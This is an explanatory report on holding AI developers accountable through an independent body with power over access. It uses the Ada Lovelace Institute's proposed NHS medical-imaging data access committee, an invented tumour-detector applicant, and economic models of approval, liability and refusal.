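# External scrutiny of AI systems by an independent body with power over access

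## What does it mean to hold an AI developer to account?

External scrutiny of AI is the examination of an AI system, or of a project to build one, by people outside the organisation that builds it. Regulators, hospital committees, ethics boards, academics and journalists all carry it out. Many can only publish a criticism or make a recommendation. Some also have power over access, meaning they can approve, deny or remove the developer's access to something it needs, such as patient records, a market or a place to run the system. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) sets out a design that relies on this power, in which a committee controls access to medical images from the UK's National Health Service (NHS).

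The demand for scrutiny grew as public bodies began to rely on machine predictions. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) gives examples of police departments that use algorithms to predict crime, school districts that use them in decisions to fire teachers, and fire departments that use them to decide where to inspect first. Errors in such systems can reinforce themselves. If a model wrongly marks a district as high-crime, more officers go there and make more arrests, and the arrests become training data that seem to confirm the original mistake. People who rely on the predictions have trouble spotting this, which is one reason to have outsiders examine the systems.

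Suppose a company asks a group of hospitals for 200,000 chest scans to train a system that flags possible tumours. The company is the developer. The hospitals are the deploying institution, meaning the organisation that supplies data for an AI system or uses it, and here they may do both. The public includes the patients in the scans and the patients whose scans the finished system will read, two groups that only partly overlap.

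### Bovens's definition

It is easy to agree that the company should be "accountable", but that settles almost nothing. The word comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they possessed, whereas citizens now expect the authorities to account to them. The meaning has also broadened. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" because people use it for transparency, equity, efficiency and integrity alike.

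Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration writing about the European Union, wanted a yes-or-no test of whether an agency is subject to accountability. He therefore defined accountability narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The Ada Lovelace Institute adopts the same definition in *Ethics and accountability in practice*, and sets aside the other common sense of the word, in which accountability is a virtue that developers strive for.

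The relation starts with information. The company tells the forum where its existing data came from, how often its prototype misses a tumour, which patients and scanners it has tried the system on, and why it thinks the results are good enough. Bovens says the account must go to a particular forum, the actor must feel a duty to give it, and it must contain reasons, so publicity material does not count. Without this stage, the forum may still have power, but must use it without this information. Hospitals that turned the company down because a board member disliked its owners would be controlling it without holding it to account. Bovens likewise treats accountability as one form of control, distinct from direct orders and financial incentives, which do not depend on the actor explaining anything.

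Next the forum questions the actor and judges its answers. A radiologist on a panel might ask why the company tested only on scans from new machines. A patient might ask who will see the images. Either can dispute the company's facts, or accept them and object to its conduct. A company that reports honestly and at length is still not being held to account if nobody can question it and judge its answers.

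Consequences are the last element, and scholars have disagreed about whether they belong in the definition at all. On one view, an actor that has to report, justify itself and debate is already accountable. Bovens sided with two other scholars of government, Mulgan and Strom, who held that the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from merely passing on information. The sanction need not be imposed, so a panel that approves every application can still hold companies to account, provided that refusal is a real possibility.

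He then loosened the requirement by replacing "sanction" with "consequences". "Sanction" seemed to him too legal and too negative, since it would leave out ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but can be very effective at getting people redress. The consequences he counts include fines, a minister's resignation, the ordeal of explaining oneself in front of television cameras, and a veto. The forum does not have to impose them itself. For example, an audit office may expose waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

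Counting bad publicity as a consequence is perhaps too generous here. Any critic with a readership could then claim to supply consequences, and it would be hard to say that AI oversight lacks them. Bovens's distinction by the power the forum holds is more useful. In vertical accountability, the forum has formal power over the actor, as a court does. In horizontal accountability, the actor gives its account voluntarily or out of moral duty. Diagonal accountability lies between them, as when an inspectorate with few powers of its own reports to a minister or a parliament that has them. A committee that can refuse the scans has a vertical relation to the company, at least over the scans. An advisory body that can question and recommend but cannot stop the company has at best a diagonal relation, and only if someone with power reads its reports.

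Bovens's account does not fully fit this case. He treats accountability as retrospective and classes advance consultation as something else, but the company asks for the scans before it has finished the system. By then, however, it has already made choices that a panel can ask about. Bovens also mentions ministers who must justify their positions to a parliamentary committee before they go to Brussels, and may have to change them if the committee is not convinced. Still, a committee that looks at a proposal once and never sees the company again does only part of what he describes. The rest depends on withdrawal, in which the forum removes access it had granted.

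### Transparency, audit and legal liability

If the company publishes everything, including its code, its test results and the list of hospitals, that transparency secures at most the information stage. Bovens calls openness a prerequisite for accountability, but no particular forum has to examine what the company has published. Kemper and Kolkman reached the same conclusion about algorithms in *Transparent to whom*, arguing that nobody can hold them accountable without a critical audience. Wieringa (2020) also points out in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms* that seeing how a system works does not tell anyone why somebody judged it good enough, or why they wanted it in the first place, which is what a panel would most want to know.

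An audit goes further, because somebody competent examines the system. Auditors may read the code, or give the system cases that differ in only one respect and compare the results. *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) describes how German journalists used such comparisons to test a system that scored job candidates from video. They found that adding a bookcase to the background changed the scores significantly. The finding was damning, but it gave rejected candidates no remedy, and many would not even know that an algorithm had turned them down.

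*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) compares the accountability process with a seven-stage model of auditing, which other researchers based on expert interviews and a review of 435 audit tools. The auditing stages that correspond to sanctions are communication and "advocacy", in which auditors tell an audience what they found, and this may lead to change. An audit therefore produces information and a judgement, but any consequences depend on whoever reads it. If hospitals refuse to sign a contract without a clean audit, the audit becomes part of an accountability relation in which the hospitals, rather than the auditors, impose the sanction.

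Courts can impose severe consequences, and Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because judges apply detailed standards. But it can be hard to get a case heard. In US federal courts, a claimant must show an injury that is "concrete and particularized" and "actual or imminent", and Metcalf and colleagues argue that harms from algorithms often fail this test. Black video creators sued YouTube, alleging that it restricted their videos because of racial discrimination. The claims failed, and without documentation of how the flagging worked, nobody could properly decide whether the creators were right.

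The tumour system could cause the same elusive kind of harm. If it misses slightly more cancers in one group of patients than in another, the harm will be clear in the statistics, but there may be no individual patient who can show that the system caused their missed diagnosis. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between machine learning, which works on populations, and courts, which mostly hear claims from individuals. Their evidence is largely American, and European law has done better in at least one case they cite, where ride-hailing drivers won disclosure from Uber and Ola of data about their earnings, work assignments and suspensions.

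### Who answers to whom when the subject is an algorithm

Bovens developed his scheme with officials in mind. Wieringa applied it to algorithms, collecting 242 articles from 2008 to 2018 and sorting the 93 most important by how they described the actor, the forum, the relation between them, the content of the account and the consequences. In the resulting definition, there are several actors and several forums, and the account covers a system from the first plan to its use.

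Several actors can be accountable for an AI system, because one person decides that it is needed, another builds it and a third uses it, often in different organisations. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* (2021) illustrates it with an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to detect her correctly, the safety driver was distracted, and the manufacturer's emergency brake was off because it interfered with the self-driving system. The driver is accountable under some causal models of the crash, in which the driver had direct influence over the car, but not under another, in which the driver had none. The division is somewhat cleaner when a company supplies hospitals with a system that flags scans. The company answers for how it trained the system, and the hospitals answer for what their doctors do with the flags.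 Busuioc argues that an examination has to cover both levels, and that the actors are the humans who provide, buy and use the system.

Kun sometimes writes of questioning and sanctioning the AI itself. Metcalf and colleagues had already called this mistake a grammatical illusion, because "algorithmic accountability" sounds like a property an algorithm could have, when accountability lies in what developers, regulators and the public can demand of one another.

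The forum can vary, as the actor can. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper et al., 2022) notes that it can include people other than those harmed. One organisation can also be both forum and actor. The hospitals are a forum for the company, which needs their scans, and an actor towards their patients, who may want to know why a company has them. An actor can be accountable to one party and not to another. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) cites the World Bank, which two political scientists found remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Metcalf and colleagues add the public to Bovens's pair as a third party that can challenge the forum, because they argue that the forum's judgements would otherwise drift towards the developer's interests.

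### Power over access

Consequences are the least developed part of the writing on algorithms. Wieringa found that many authors called for new administrative bodies to oversee algorithms, but few had worked out what form these should take. The risks she lists include forums with "little means to enforce" and "virtue-washing", in which companies that nobody can compel make a display of good conduct. A study by the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Open Government Partnership found that the first wave of government policy on algorithms ranged from legally binding commitments to voluntary guidelines.

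Kun judged in 2025 that neither market pressure nor law could reliably make AI products accountable. In the other industries he used for comparison, companies do not have to be unusually virtuous to accept checks on their products. Makers of networking equipment submit to compatibility tests because customers will not buy a WiFi hotspot that works with only some devices, and car companies undergo roadworthiness inspections because the law requires them.

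A forum with power over access tries to create the same situation deliberately. It can control several kinds of access:

- Data: a panel decides who may use a dataset, such as hospital scans, that a developer cannot easily collect for itself.
- A market: a regulator keeps a product off sale until it has approved it, as happens with many medical devices.
- A deployment site: a hospital or police force, or a body set over it, decides whether a system may run there.
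- Funding: a funder makes a grant or contract conditional on review, and can stop the payments.

This report tests the claim that an independent forum with power over access supplies the third stage of accountability, consequences, which most AI oversight lacks. The NHS design is meant to combine all three stages in one committee. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, that committee would hold developers to account during their assessment and decide who gets the images.

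The claim could fail in several ways. The company may be able to get scans elsewhere, for example by buying them abroad, and so lose little by refusing. The committee may not be able to tell a good account from a bad one. It may also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the developers it is meant to judge. Even a committee with complete control of the scans would face a problem that Lechterman raises about accountability in general, which is that accountability checks conduct against a standard but cannot supply the standard. If nobody has settled how many missed tumours are too many, the committee has to decide, and the company can reasonably question its authority to do so.

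There is also little systematic measurement. Horton (2026), in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, reports the institute's warning that the UK government still lacks ways to measure whether its AI oversight mechanisms work. Anyone testing the claim has to examine how developers responded when particular bodies objected, including some with power over access and some without.

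## How would a committee that controls access to medical scans work?

The National Medical Imaging Platform was a plan for one large collection of chest X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans from across the NHS, which companies and researchers could apply to use. It came from the NHS AI Lab, a programme begun in 2019 to speed up the safe adoption of AI in health care. The platform would have extended a smaller database of chest images that the NHS built early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that the Nuffield Foundation established, agreed to work out how the Lab should assess applicants. The plan was still tentative when the institute signed its *Memorandum of understanding (MoU) for algorithmic impact assessment project* (2021) with NHSX, then the health service's digital unit, and agreed to recommend steps to take "if the NHS AI Lab were to set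 up" the platform.

The Ada Lovelace Institute based its answer on the algorithmic impact assessment, a written assessment of how an AI system could affect people, normally made before anyone uses the system. The AI Now Institute had proposed such assessments for public agencies, modelled on older ones in fields such as environmental policy. In early 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute knew of only one version in use, in Canada, and counted four completed assessments there. Canadian federal civil servants answer 60 questions online about a system they plan to buy or use. Their answers produce a weighted score, from little or no impact to very high impact, and the department publishes the result.

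Canadian departments fill in the form about their own systems. The institute wanted someone else to judge the answers, so it chose a data access committee, a panel that decides who may use a controlled dataset and on what terms. The NHS already had such panels, including one for the Covid chest database.

This example returns to the company that wants chest scans for its tumour detector. The events are invented, but they follow the institute's procedure.

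### From the first form to the vote

The company's own staff start the assessment, with no outsiders present. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *NMIP algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), a guide for applicants, the team meets for two or three hours and a notetaker spends another hour or two writing up the answers. The team describes the system and the people it would affect, then works through common problems, such as whether it could lead to discrimination or more surveillance. The team then considers a best case and two worst cases, one in which the system fails and one in which it works as intended but still does harm. The second worst case is more useful for assessing a tumour detector, since radiologists might stop looking carefully at scans the system hasn't flagged. Finally, the team ranks each harm by its importance, its urgency, and how hard it would be to put right and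 to detect, and proposes remedies.

Unlike the Canadian officials, the team does not get an overall score. The institute left scoring out because medical device rules already sorted products into risk classes, and because it wanted developers to think about a wider range of effects, including effects on society. Without scores, the committee cannot easily rank applications.

In the second step, the committee filters applications. An administrator checks that the form is complete and passes it to a few committee members, who must declare any conflict of interest. They consider the quality of the science, whether the answers avoid jargon, and whether the project would put patients or clinicians at unacceptable risk. The NHS AI Lab worried about the number of applications and suggested sending only some projects to the public workshop that comes next. The institute recommended sending every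 project that passed the filter because, without past workshops to go on, the Lab would be guessing what participants would find.

For the workshop, the Lab recruits and pays a panel of 25 to 30 patients and members of the public, who should differ in age, region, ethnic background, income and health. Between 8 and 12 of them consider each project in a three-hour session. The company presents its system in plain English for 20 minutes and takes questions for another 20. The panellists then spend 45 to 60 minutes working out whom the system could help or harm, while the company's staff only watch unless the facilitator asks them to settle a factual point. The panellists vote on which concerns matter most, and the developers can then ask them to explain. At least one independent expert, called a "critical friend", sits in to help the panellists.

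Suppose one panellist asks how well the system will read images from the old scanner at her local hospital, and another asks whether the company could sell the finished system to life insurers. The company has not thought about old scanners, and it gives a vague answer about insurers.

An NHS rapporteur writes a separate account of the session and the panellists check it for accuracy, so the committee will not have to rely on the company's version of what the panellists said.

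In an earlier draft, applicants ran the workshops themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute dropped this after interviewing developers, some of whom lacked the staff or money, and because it feared that applicants would play down the panellists' criticisms. Although it concluded that the organiser should ideally be independent of both the applicants and the NHS, it gave the job to the NHS AI Lab. It also allowed the facilitator to be a researcher from the applicant's own organisation if they stayed impartial. This is an odd concession, since the facilitator leads the discussion and decides when the developers may speak.

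The panel would be fairly cheap. The institute's estimates for recruiting, administering and paying it add up to between £18,800 and £27,700 for a batch of five projects, or at most about £5,500 a project, excluding staff and venues. The actual cost might be lower, because the estimates count all 30 panellists as attending all five workshops, while the design needs only 8 to 12 at each.

In the fourth step, which the institute calls synthesis, the company revises its assessment based on the workshop. The guide allows one to three hours for this. The panellists then have two to four weeks to comment on the company's plans by email, and they can tell the committee whether they think the system should be permissible. The invented company adds a plan to test its system separately on images from older scanners but writes nothing about insurers.

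The revised assessment and the rapporteur's account go to the committee, which has at least eleven members:

- a chair, whose own institution must be independent
- a deputy chair, also independent, who comes from civil society or a group that defends patients' rights
- two representatives of patients
- two social scientists
- one specialist in law and data ethics
- one biomedical scientist
- one computer scientist or AI specialist
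- two members of the NHS AI Lab

Four technical reviewers can comment on privacy and security. The committee also sees the company's data protection impact assessment, a separate document on individual privacy. The company's lead researcher and a member of its technical team attend to present their case.

Under the committee's guidelines, members compare the company's assessment directly with the rapporteur's account to find anything the company has changed or left out. They also consider whether a patient affected by the system would accept the proposed remedies as reasonable. If the two accounts differ significantly, the committee can refuse access or tell the company to revise its work again.

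In this case, the missing insurers are easy to spot, and the committee votes seven to four to refuse, which is enough because a decision needs only a simple majority. If there had been no majority, the chair would have referred the case to an appeals body. The case would also go to that body if the project's leader had "grave concerns" that the decision created unreasonable risk for the project. The institute did not name the appeals body, and its terms of reference give panellists no way to appeal an approval they think was wrong.

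The company rules out sales to insurers and applies again instead of appealing. The committee approves the new application by eight votes to three. If the platform followed the Covid database's practice, the company would sign a contract and a data access agreement before it received any scans.

### After approval

The committee must report its decision on the platform's website within a month. The company first gets two weeks to add replies to any concerns the committee raised. The Lab then publishes the finished assessment with the name of someone at the company who will answer questions.

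It is less clear what the public would see of the earlier refusal. In its main report, the Ada Lovelace Institute planned to publish assessments that had been through the workshop, which would include the company's first attempt. Its guide for applicants required publication only from those who had won access. Some of the people the institute interviewed had warned that publishing unsuccessful assessments could create legal liability. If the Lab followed the guide, the public might learn of the refusal without seeing the assessment that left out the insurers, which is the most informative document in the episode.

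The seventh step is revision. The company should update its assessment whenever the system or its use changes significantly, and in any case after two years, because people may not recognise a significant change when it happens. The committee can make revision a condition of continued access; otherwise, the guide only encourages it.

Eighteen months after the approval, the invented company signs a contract with an insurer after all. It should revise its assessment, but it says nothing, and the committee learns of the contract from a newspaper. The committee votes to disable the company's access to the scans. The institute's terms of reference give the committee this power, but they contain no procedure for discovering that a company has broken a commitment. By then the company has already trained its system, and disabling access does not undo the training.

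The committee does not monitor harm once a system is in use in hospitals. The institute left that to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the UK's regulator of medical devices, which already received reports of incidents. The institute accepted that its assessment might be better at identifying possible harms than at addressing them.

### Why not let developers assess themselves?

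Developers know their systems best, and they may learn more from examining their own assumptions than from satisfying an inspector. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore kept a private self-assessment exercise at the start. But it worried that an assessment could fail in two ways. A team might carefully document serious harms and carry on regardless, or it might do a poor assessment and then point to the completed form as a justification. An outside committee can catch a poor assessment by reading the form critically, but it needs the power to refuse access to stop a team that carries on despite serious harms.

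Many proposals would rely on legislation to make companies submit to scrutiny. Researchers at Data & Society, an American research group, had argued that impact assessments need a source of legitimacy, such as a legal mandate. The UK had no law requiring algorithmic impact assessments, and the Ada Lovelace Institute did not expect one in time for its project, so it used control of the scans instead. A company fills in the assessment form because it wants the data. This is a clever substitute, but it works only where there is a dataset to control. The institute said that most of its forms and exercises could be reused elsewhere, but that users outside data access would need another way to make anyone complete them.

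It also thought existing checks left a gap. Research ethics committees examined how a study treated its subjects but not the wider effects of the research on society. Data protection assessments focused on individual privacy, and organisations did not have to publish them. Device regulation dealt mainly with risks to the individual patient.

A system for detecting diabetic eye disease in Thailand shows what such checks can miss. Researchers found that its success depended on a clinic having a stable internet connection and good enough lighting for the photographs. When the system could not read an image, the fallback was to refer the patient to a hospital, which was a poor solution for people who struggled to travel that far. The researchers learned this by talking to clinicians, so the case is good evidence for consulting the people who will use a system. It is weaker evidence for the institute's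 workshop, where most participants are patients and members of the public.

The committee would give the panellists some influence over a company that could otherwise ignore them. They cannot block a project, but the company knows that the committee can, and that its members will read the rapporteur's account. The NHS can set terms before it hands over patients' images, and people outside the process can read the published assessments and question the company. The institute also expected the committee's decisions to form something like case law, so that later applicants would know which harms to address.

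The panel's influence would still be indirect. The institute said that ideally patients would take part in design decisions and meet again to judge whether a system should go into use, but it left both ideas outside the scope of its study.

### Weaknesses the institute admitted

Only two of the eleven members represent patients, and the Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledged that this might weaken patients' ability to pass judgement. The deputy chair could be an ally, and the institute suggested that one or two workshop panellists should ideally have full seats. Even so, the patient representatives would need to persuade several experts or officials to reach a majority of six. The committee could also approve the use of patients' scans with neither representative present, because a valid meeting requires only half of the independent members, including a biomedical scientist and a social scientist,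 plus either the chair or the deputy chair.

The institute also worried about the committee's expertise and thought its members might need extra support. Data access committees have mostly dealt with privacy and the rights of the people whose data is used. This one would also have to judge whether a tumour detector might widen health inequalities or change how radiologists work, and there was no agreed standard for a good impact assessment.

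The committee would also sit inside the NHS. The institute recognised that members might come under political pressure or favour decisions that served wider NHS aims, and said that an independent third party would be better. The concern is more serious because the NHS AI Lab, which existed to get AI adopted, would hold two seats, set the members' hourly pay and run the workshops whose findings the members relied on.

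Finally, the committee had no basis in statute, so no law would oblige the NHS to keep it. The institute warned that the committee's position would be uncertain if the NHS moved the money elsewhere.

The institute described the evidence for impact assessments as "predominantly theoretical" or borrowed from other fields, and nobody yet knew whether they reduced harm in practice. The institute called its own work a study of how to design a process, and said the NHS would have to run trials to learn whether developers considered more impacts and whether fewer harms followed.

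### What became of the design

The Lab reported that it had started such a trial. NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI* describes the assessment as "being trialled" for access to national collections of medical images, such as the Covid chest database. The page was last edited in February 2026, but a banner at the top describes the programme as completed, so the present tense is probably left over from an earlier version.

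The Covid database was a sensible place to start because it had real images and a procedure for deciding who could use them. Its committee already considered an applicant's track record, the scientific merit of the project and the likely benefit to patients. A trial could have compared applications before and after the new assessment. However, NHS England does not appear to have published any results, so it is unknown how many developers took part, whether the committee refused any of them because of the assessment, or whether a workshop led anyone to change a system.

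The larger platform may never have existed. It was still a proposal in February 2022. NHS England's *AI Imaging*, an undated page, says the NHS is "now looking to extend" the Covid database into the platform, and NHS England's *NCCID case study setting standards for testing artificial intelligence*, also undated, describes a broader imaging platform as an aim. There seems to be no public record of the platform opening or of its committee deciding an application. The Lab did plan to pilot a similarly named platform, which NHS England's *AI Deployment Platform* describes as a store where hospitals could choose approved imaging tools. That platform was meant to get finished products into hospitals and did not give developers scans to train on.

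The University of Edinburgh evaluated the whole Lab for NHS England and published its report in April 2025. Digital Health News' *Evaluation of NHS AI Lab calls for national support for AI initiatives* (2025) reports that the evaluators credited the Lab with "considerable progress" in supporting new technologies and learning how to develop and evaluate them, but found that digital change in health and care had been "slow and uneven". Hospitals had trouble adopting AI at scale, partly because it was unclear how they should buy it. The evaluators also wanted frontline staff and the public to be involved in development, which was the purpose of the workshops.

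The University of Edinburgh's published summary, *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab*, includes early evidence that some of the technologies the Lab supported saved money and improved health outcomes. It contains no finding about the imaging platform, its committee or the impact assessment, so it is not evidence that this form of oversight worked.

The evaluation helps explain why a plan like this might stall. Cresswell, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A mixed methods formative evaluation of the United Kingdom National Health Service*, observe that many AI projects in health systems remain local and never get past the early stages of development. Computer Weekly reports that the evaluators blamed the Lab's delays on the pandemic, changes of leadership, spending reviews and government restructuring, and said the many groups involved often had conflicting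 goals. Nobody has publicly tied the fate of the imaging platform to these causes. But the institute had warned that its committee would depend on NHS money, and the design relied on the Lab to recruit the panel, run the workshops and fill two of the seats. When the Lab's five-year programme ended, another part of the NHS would have had to take over all that work.

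## Why should the power to refuse or withdraw access change what developers do?

Since nobody has published results from the NHS imaging committee, the case for giving such a committee power over access rests on an argument about incentives. Economists have developed it mostly for medicines and other risky products. Applied to an AI developer, it has five premises:

1. The forum controls something that the developer wants and cannot cheaply replace.
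2. The forum is more likely to approve a careful project than a careless one.
3. The better chance of approval is worth more to the developer than the care costs.
4. After approval, the developer still has enough to lose that the threat of withdrawal keeps it careful.
5. The forum explains its decisions in public, so later applicants know what it expects.

The power to withdraw access matters after approval, and published reasons matter for companies that have not applied yet. The argument fails completely without its other premises.

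### What care is worth to the applicant

The invented company that wants chest scans for its tumour detector can prepare carefully, for example by testing its prototype on older scanners, or it can send in a quick application. If the committee refuses, the company still has its outside option, meaning whatever it can do without the NHS scans, such as buying images abroad. Comparing the expected payoffs of the two approaches gives a simple condition. The company takes care if:

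(chance of approval with care − chance without care) × (value of access − value of outside option) > cost of care

These figures are only an illustration. Suppose care raises the chance of approval from 50% to 80%. If access is worth £1m and the outside option £700,000, a refusal would cost the company £300,000. Care is then worth 30% of that, or £90,000, so the company will take care if doing so costs £50,000. If the outside option is worth £900,000, care is worth only £30,000 and the company sends in the quick application. The company stops taking care once the outside option is worth more than about £833,000.

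The committee's leverage comes from the difference between what access is worth to the company and what its best alternative is worth. If a dataset were worth £10m to the company but it could find a substitute worth £9.9m, losing access would cost it only £100,000, so the committee would have little leverage.

Strictness alone does not help. A committee that refuses nine applications in ten, regardless of how careful the applicants are, gives companies as little reason to take care as one that approves everybody. With the £0.7m outside option, care has to raise the chance of approval by about 17 percentage points before it pays. The committee also has to distinguish real care from paperwork that imitates it. If polished paperwork costs £10,000 and raises the chance of approval by 20 percentage points, a company would choose it over real care, because the paperwork leaves the company £50,000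 better off and real care only £40,000.

This model leaves out developers who would be careful anyway, whether from conscience or because their customers demand it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models the second motive. Businesses that build on an AI model bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay its provider more for a safer one, and competition among those businesses generally increases the provider's investment in safety. A forum would only need to supply the incentive that the market lacks. That could still be a lot for a tumour detector, because the hospital buys it but the patient suffers most of the harm when it misses a tumour.

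### Why drug companies run trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the usual example of a body with this power, since a company cannot market a new drug to American doctors without its approval. A trial is expensive and may show that the drug does not work, so a company that could sell the drug anyway would have good reason not to run one. The FDA requires a trial before it approves the drug. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), this puts the burden on the manufacturer to show that the drug is safe and effective, rather than on the public or the authorities to find the harm. The FDA and the company agree beforehand on what the trial should measure. The institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

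*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models this reasoning mathematically. A product is either good or bad for society, but nobody knows which. Testing before launch costs money and gradually changes the estimate of how likely the product is to be good. After launch, people keep learning about it at no direct cost. An ideal planner would abandon the product if the estimate fell below one threshold, launch it if the estimate rose above a higher one, and withdraw it later if enough bad news arrived. An unregulated company in the model earns the same whether the product is good or bad, so it launches immediately and never withdraws.

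That is too pessimistic for most products, because customers stop using the ones that visibly fail. It is more plausible when the failure is hard to see, as when a tumour detector misses more cancers in one group of patients.

The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's approach suits AI applications better than the general-purpose models underneath them. A regulator can check whether a tumour detector does its stated job. But people use general-purpose models in ways that nobody listed in advance, so it is much harder to agree on what a trial should measure. For those models, the institute suggests that the way financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system may be a better guide, along with mandatory documentation of training data. It also points out that a drug stays the same after approval, whereas developers keep updating AI systems.

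Politicians and scientists still argue over whether AI in general should need approval. *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton supports the idea. *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes the outgoing adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruling out formal licensing.

A data access committee has the easier task of judging specific applications, but it can demand less evidence than the FDA can. A drug company brings the FDA trial results, while a company that needs the scans to build its detector can offer the committee only a plan and perhaps a prototype, so much of the evidence will be predictions.

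### Could customers or courts do the job instead?

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and his co-author Greg Beato argue for "permissionless innovation", in which developers release AI systems without asking permission and improve them in response to feedback. According to Kun, they draw on an earlier writer's observation that anyone can become a ride-hailing driver, but one with a dirty car gets poor ratings and loses work. Hoffman also told Fortune (2025) that he agreed it was time to ease the rigorous regulation of technology companies.

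Relying on users to find faults after release has considerable advantages. Thousands of users will find faults that a committee of eleven would never think of, and nobody has to wait for the committee to meet. If a photo-editing app turns people's hair green, its customers will notice within the hour and the company can fix it.

Kun calls the proposal "an extremely forgiving system of accountability" and compares it to a king telling his barons to leave England if they think he plunders too much. He objects that feedback is too slow and too weak when a powerful system could do serious harm quickly. The ride-hailing comparison is also weak because a passenger can see the dirty car and choose another driver, whereas a patient usually does not choose the hospital's tumour detector and may never learn that it made a mistake. Customer feedback works well where customers suffer the failures themselves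 and can recognise them, which is true of many AI products but not of the tumour detector.

A more serious alternative is liability, where developers release what they like and pay for any harm, so no committee has to predict anything. In the model by Henry and colleagues, liability works perfectly if the company captures all the benefit of a good product and pays the whole cost of a bad one. But if a good product greatly benefits people other than its maker, full liability discourages companies from developing it. Henry and colleagues therefore recommend shielding such products from liability, and using liability where the benefits to others are small.

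Liability also works only if somebody can prove the harm and the company can pay for it. Harm is hard to prove when extra missed tumours show up only in the statistics. On the ability to pay, *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) cites earlier theoretical work which found that strict authorisation is best when harm is likely and there is a limit on fines.

In one model, penalties can discourage a company from looking for harm. The company divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its dangers, and the regulator acts only once the product is on the market. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown and fines the company for known harm, an investigation can only cost the company money, so it does not investigate. If the regulator can ban a product without proof of harm, the company has a reason to investigate, because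 its findings might persuade the regulator to allow the product. But the company has this reason only if the fines for known harm would still leave it some profit.

An applicant to a data access committee is in a similar position, because it has no access by default and cannot gain it by staying ignorant. The model also suggests a reason to ask the same of every applicant. When companies compete for a whole market, each investigates less than a monopolist would, because investigating weakens its position against the others.

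Insurers might make liability work better, a possibility that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Insurers influence developers only where developers are liable, so they do little about harms for which nobody can sue. If the law required developers to carry insurance, though, an insurer that refused cover would itself control access to the market.

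Approval and liability can also work together, because the documents a company files to win approval may later help people who sue it. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that FDA approval did not protect drug makers from lawsuits under state law, although in 2008 it had sided with a maker of medical devices.

### What refusal prevents, and what it costs

Refusal is meant to stop harmful projects, but it may fail if the developer can get data elsewhere. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledged this limit when it wrote that its committee could stop a project from proceeding "or at least, proceeding with NHS data". A company refused NHS scans may be able to buy scans abroad and build the same detector without hearing from any NHS patients. The detector might then be worse for those patients, since the foreign images may come from different scanners and a different population. A regulator that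 controls the whole national market can keep the detector out of every hospital in the country, whereas a single hospital can only keep it out of its own wards.

A gatekeeper can err by approving a system that does harm or by refusing one that would have done good. Figueroa and colleagues give examples from other industries. American regulators avoided severe harm by keeping thalidomide off the market, but they also banned cyclamate sweeteners, and experience in other countries later showed little evidence that these were harmful.

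A forum can wrongly approve a harmful system or wrongly reject a helpful one, and unless it gets better evidence, it can usually reduce one error only by making more of the other. Suppose 100 companies each apply for approval of a tumour detector, and 80 of the detectors would help patients while 20 would harm them. A lenient committee approves 76 of the helpful detectors and 10 of the harmful ones. A stricter committee approves 60 helpful detectors and 4 harmful ones. The stricter committee blocks six more harmful detectors but also sixteen more helpful ones, which is better for patients overall only if the average harmful detector does at least about 2.7 times as much harm as the average helpful one does good.

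Gatekeepers feel more pressure to avoid approving a harmful system than to avoid refusing a useful one, because patients harmed by an approved system can complain to a newspaper, while those a refused system would have saved do not know who they are. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) describes how a regulator that expects others to judge it afterwards limits or delays approval even when it is not waiting for new information. Figueroa and colleagues also expect a regulator to be too cautious if it cares more about consumers than about companies' profits. But an NHS committee that relied on a body promoting AI might well approve systems too readily.

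Delaying a useful system does harm even if the forum eventually approves it. If a detector would find 200 cancers early each year, a six-month wait means 100 fewer early diagnoses. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, critics quoted by the AI Now Institute, call licensing "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". The institute concedes that the FDA's hurdles have hindered competition between companies.

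The NHS design would probably have added months to the process. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested holding workshops in quarterly batches, so a company that just missed one could wait about three months for the next, on top of the weeks allowed for the panel's comments. That is fairly short compared with the three to seven years that Henry and colleagues cite for a medical device to get from pre-clinical testing to FDA approval, but it would matter more to a start-up with four months of money left.

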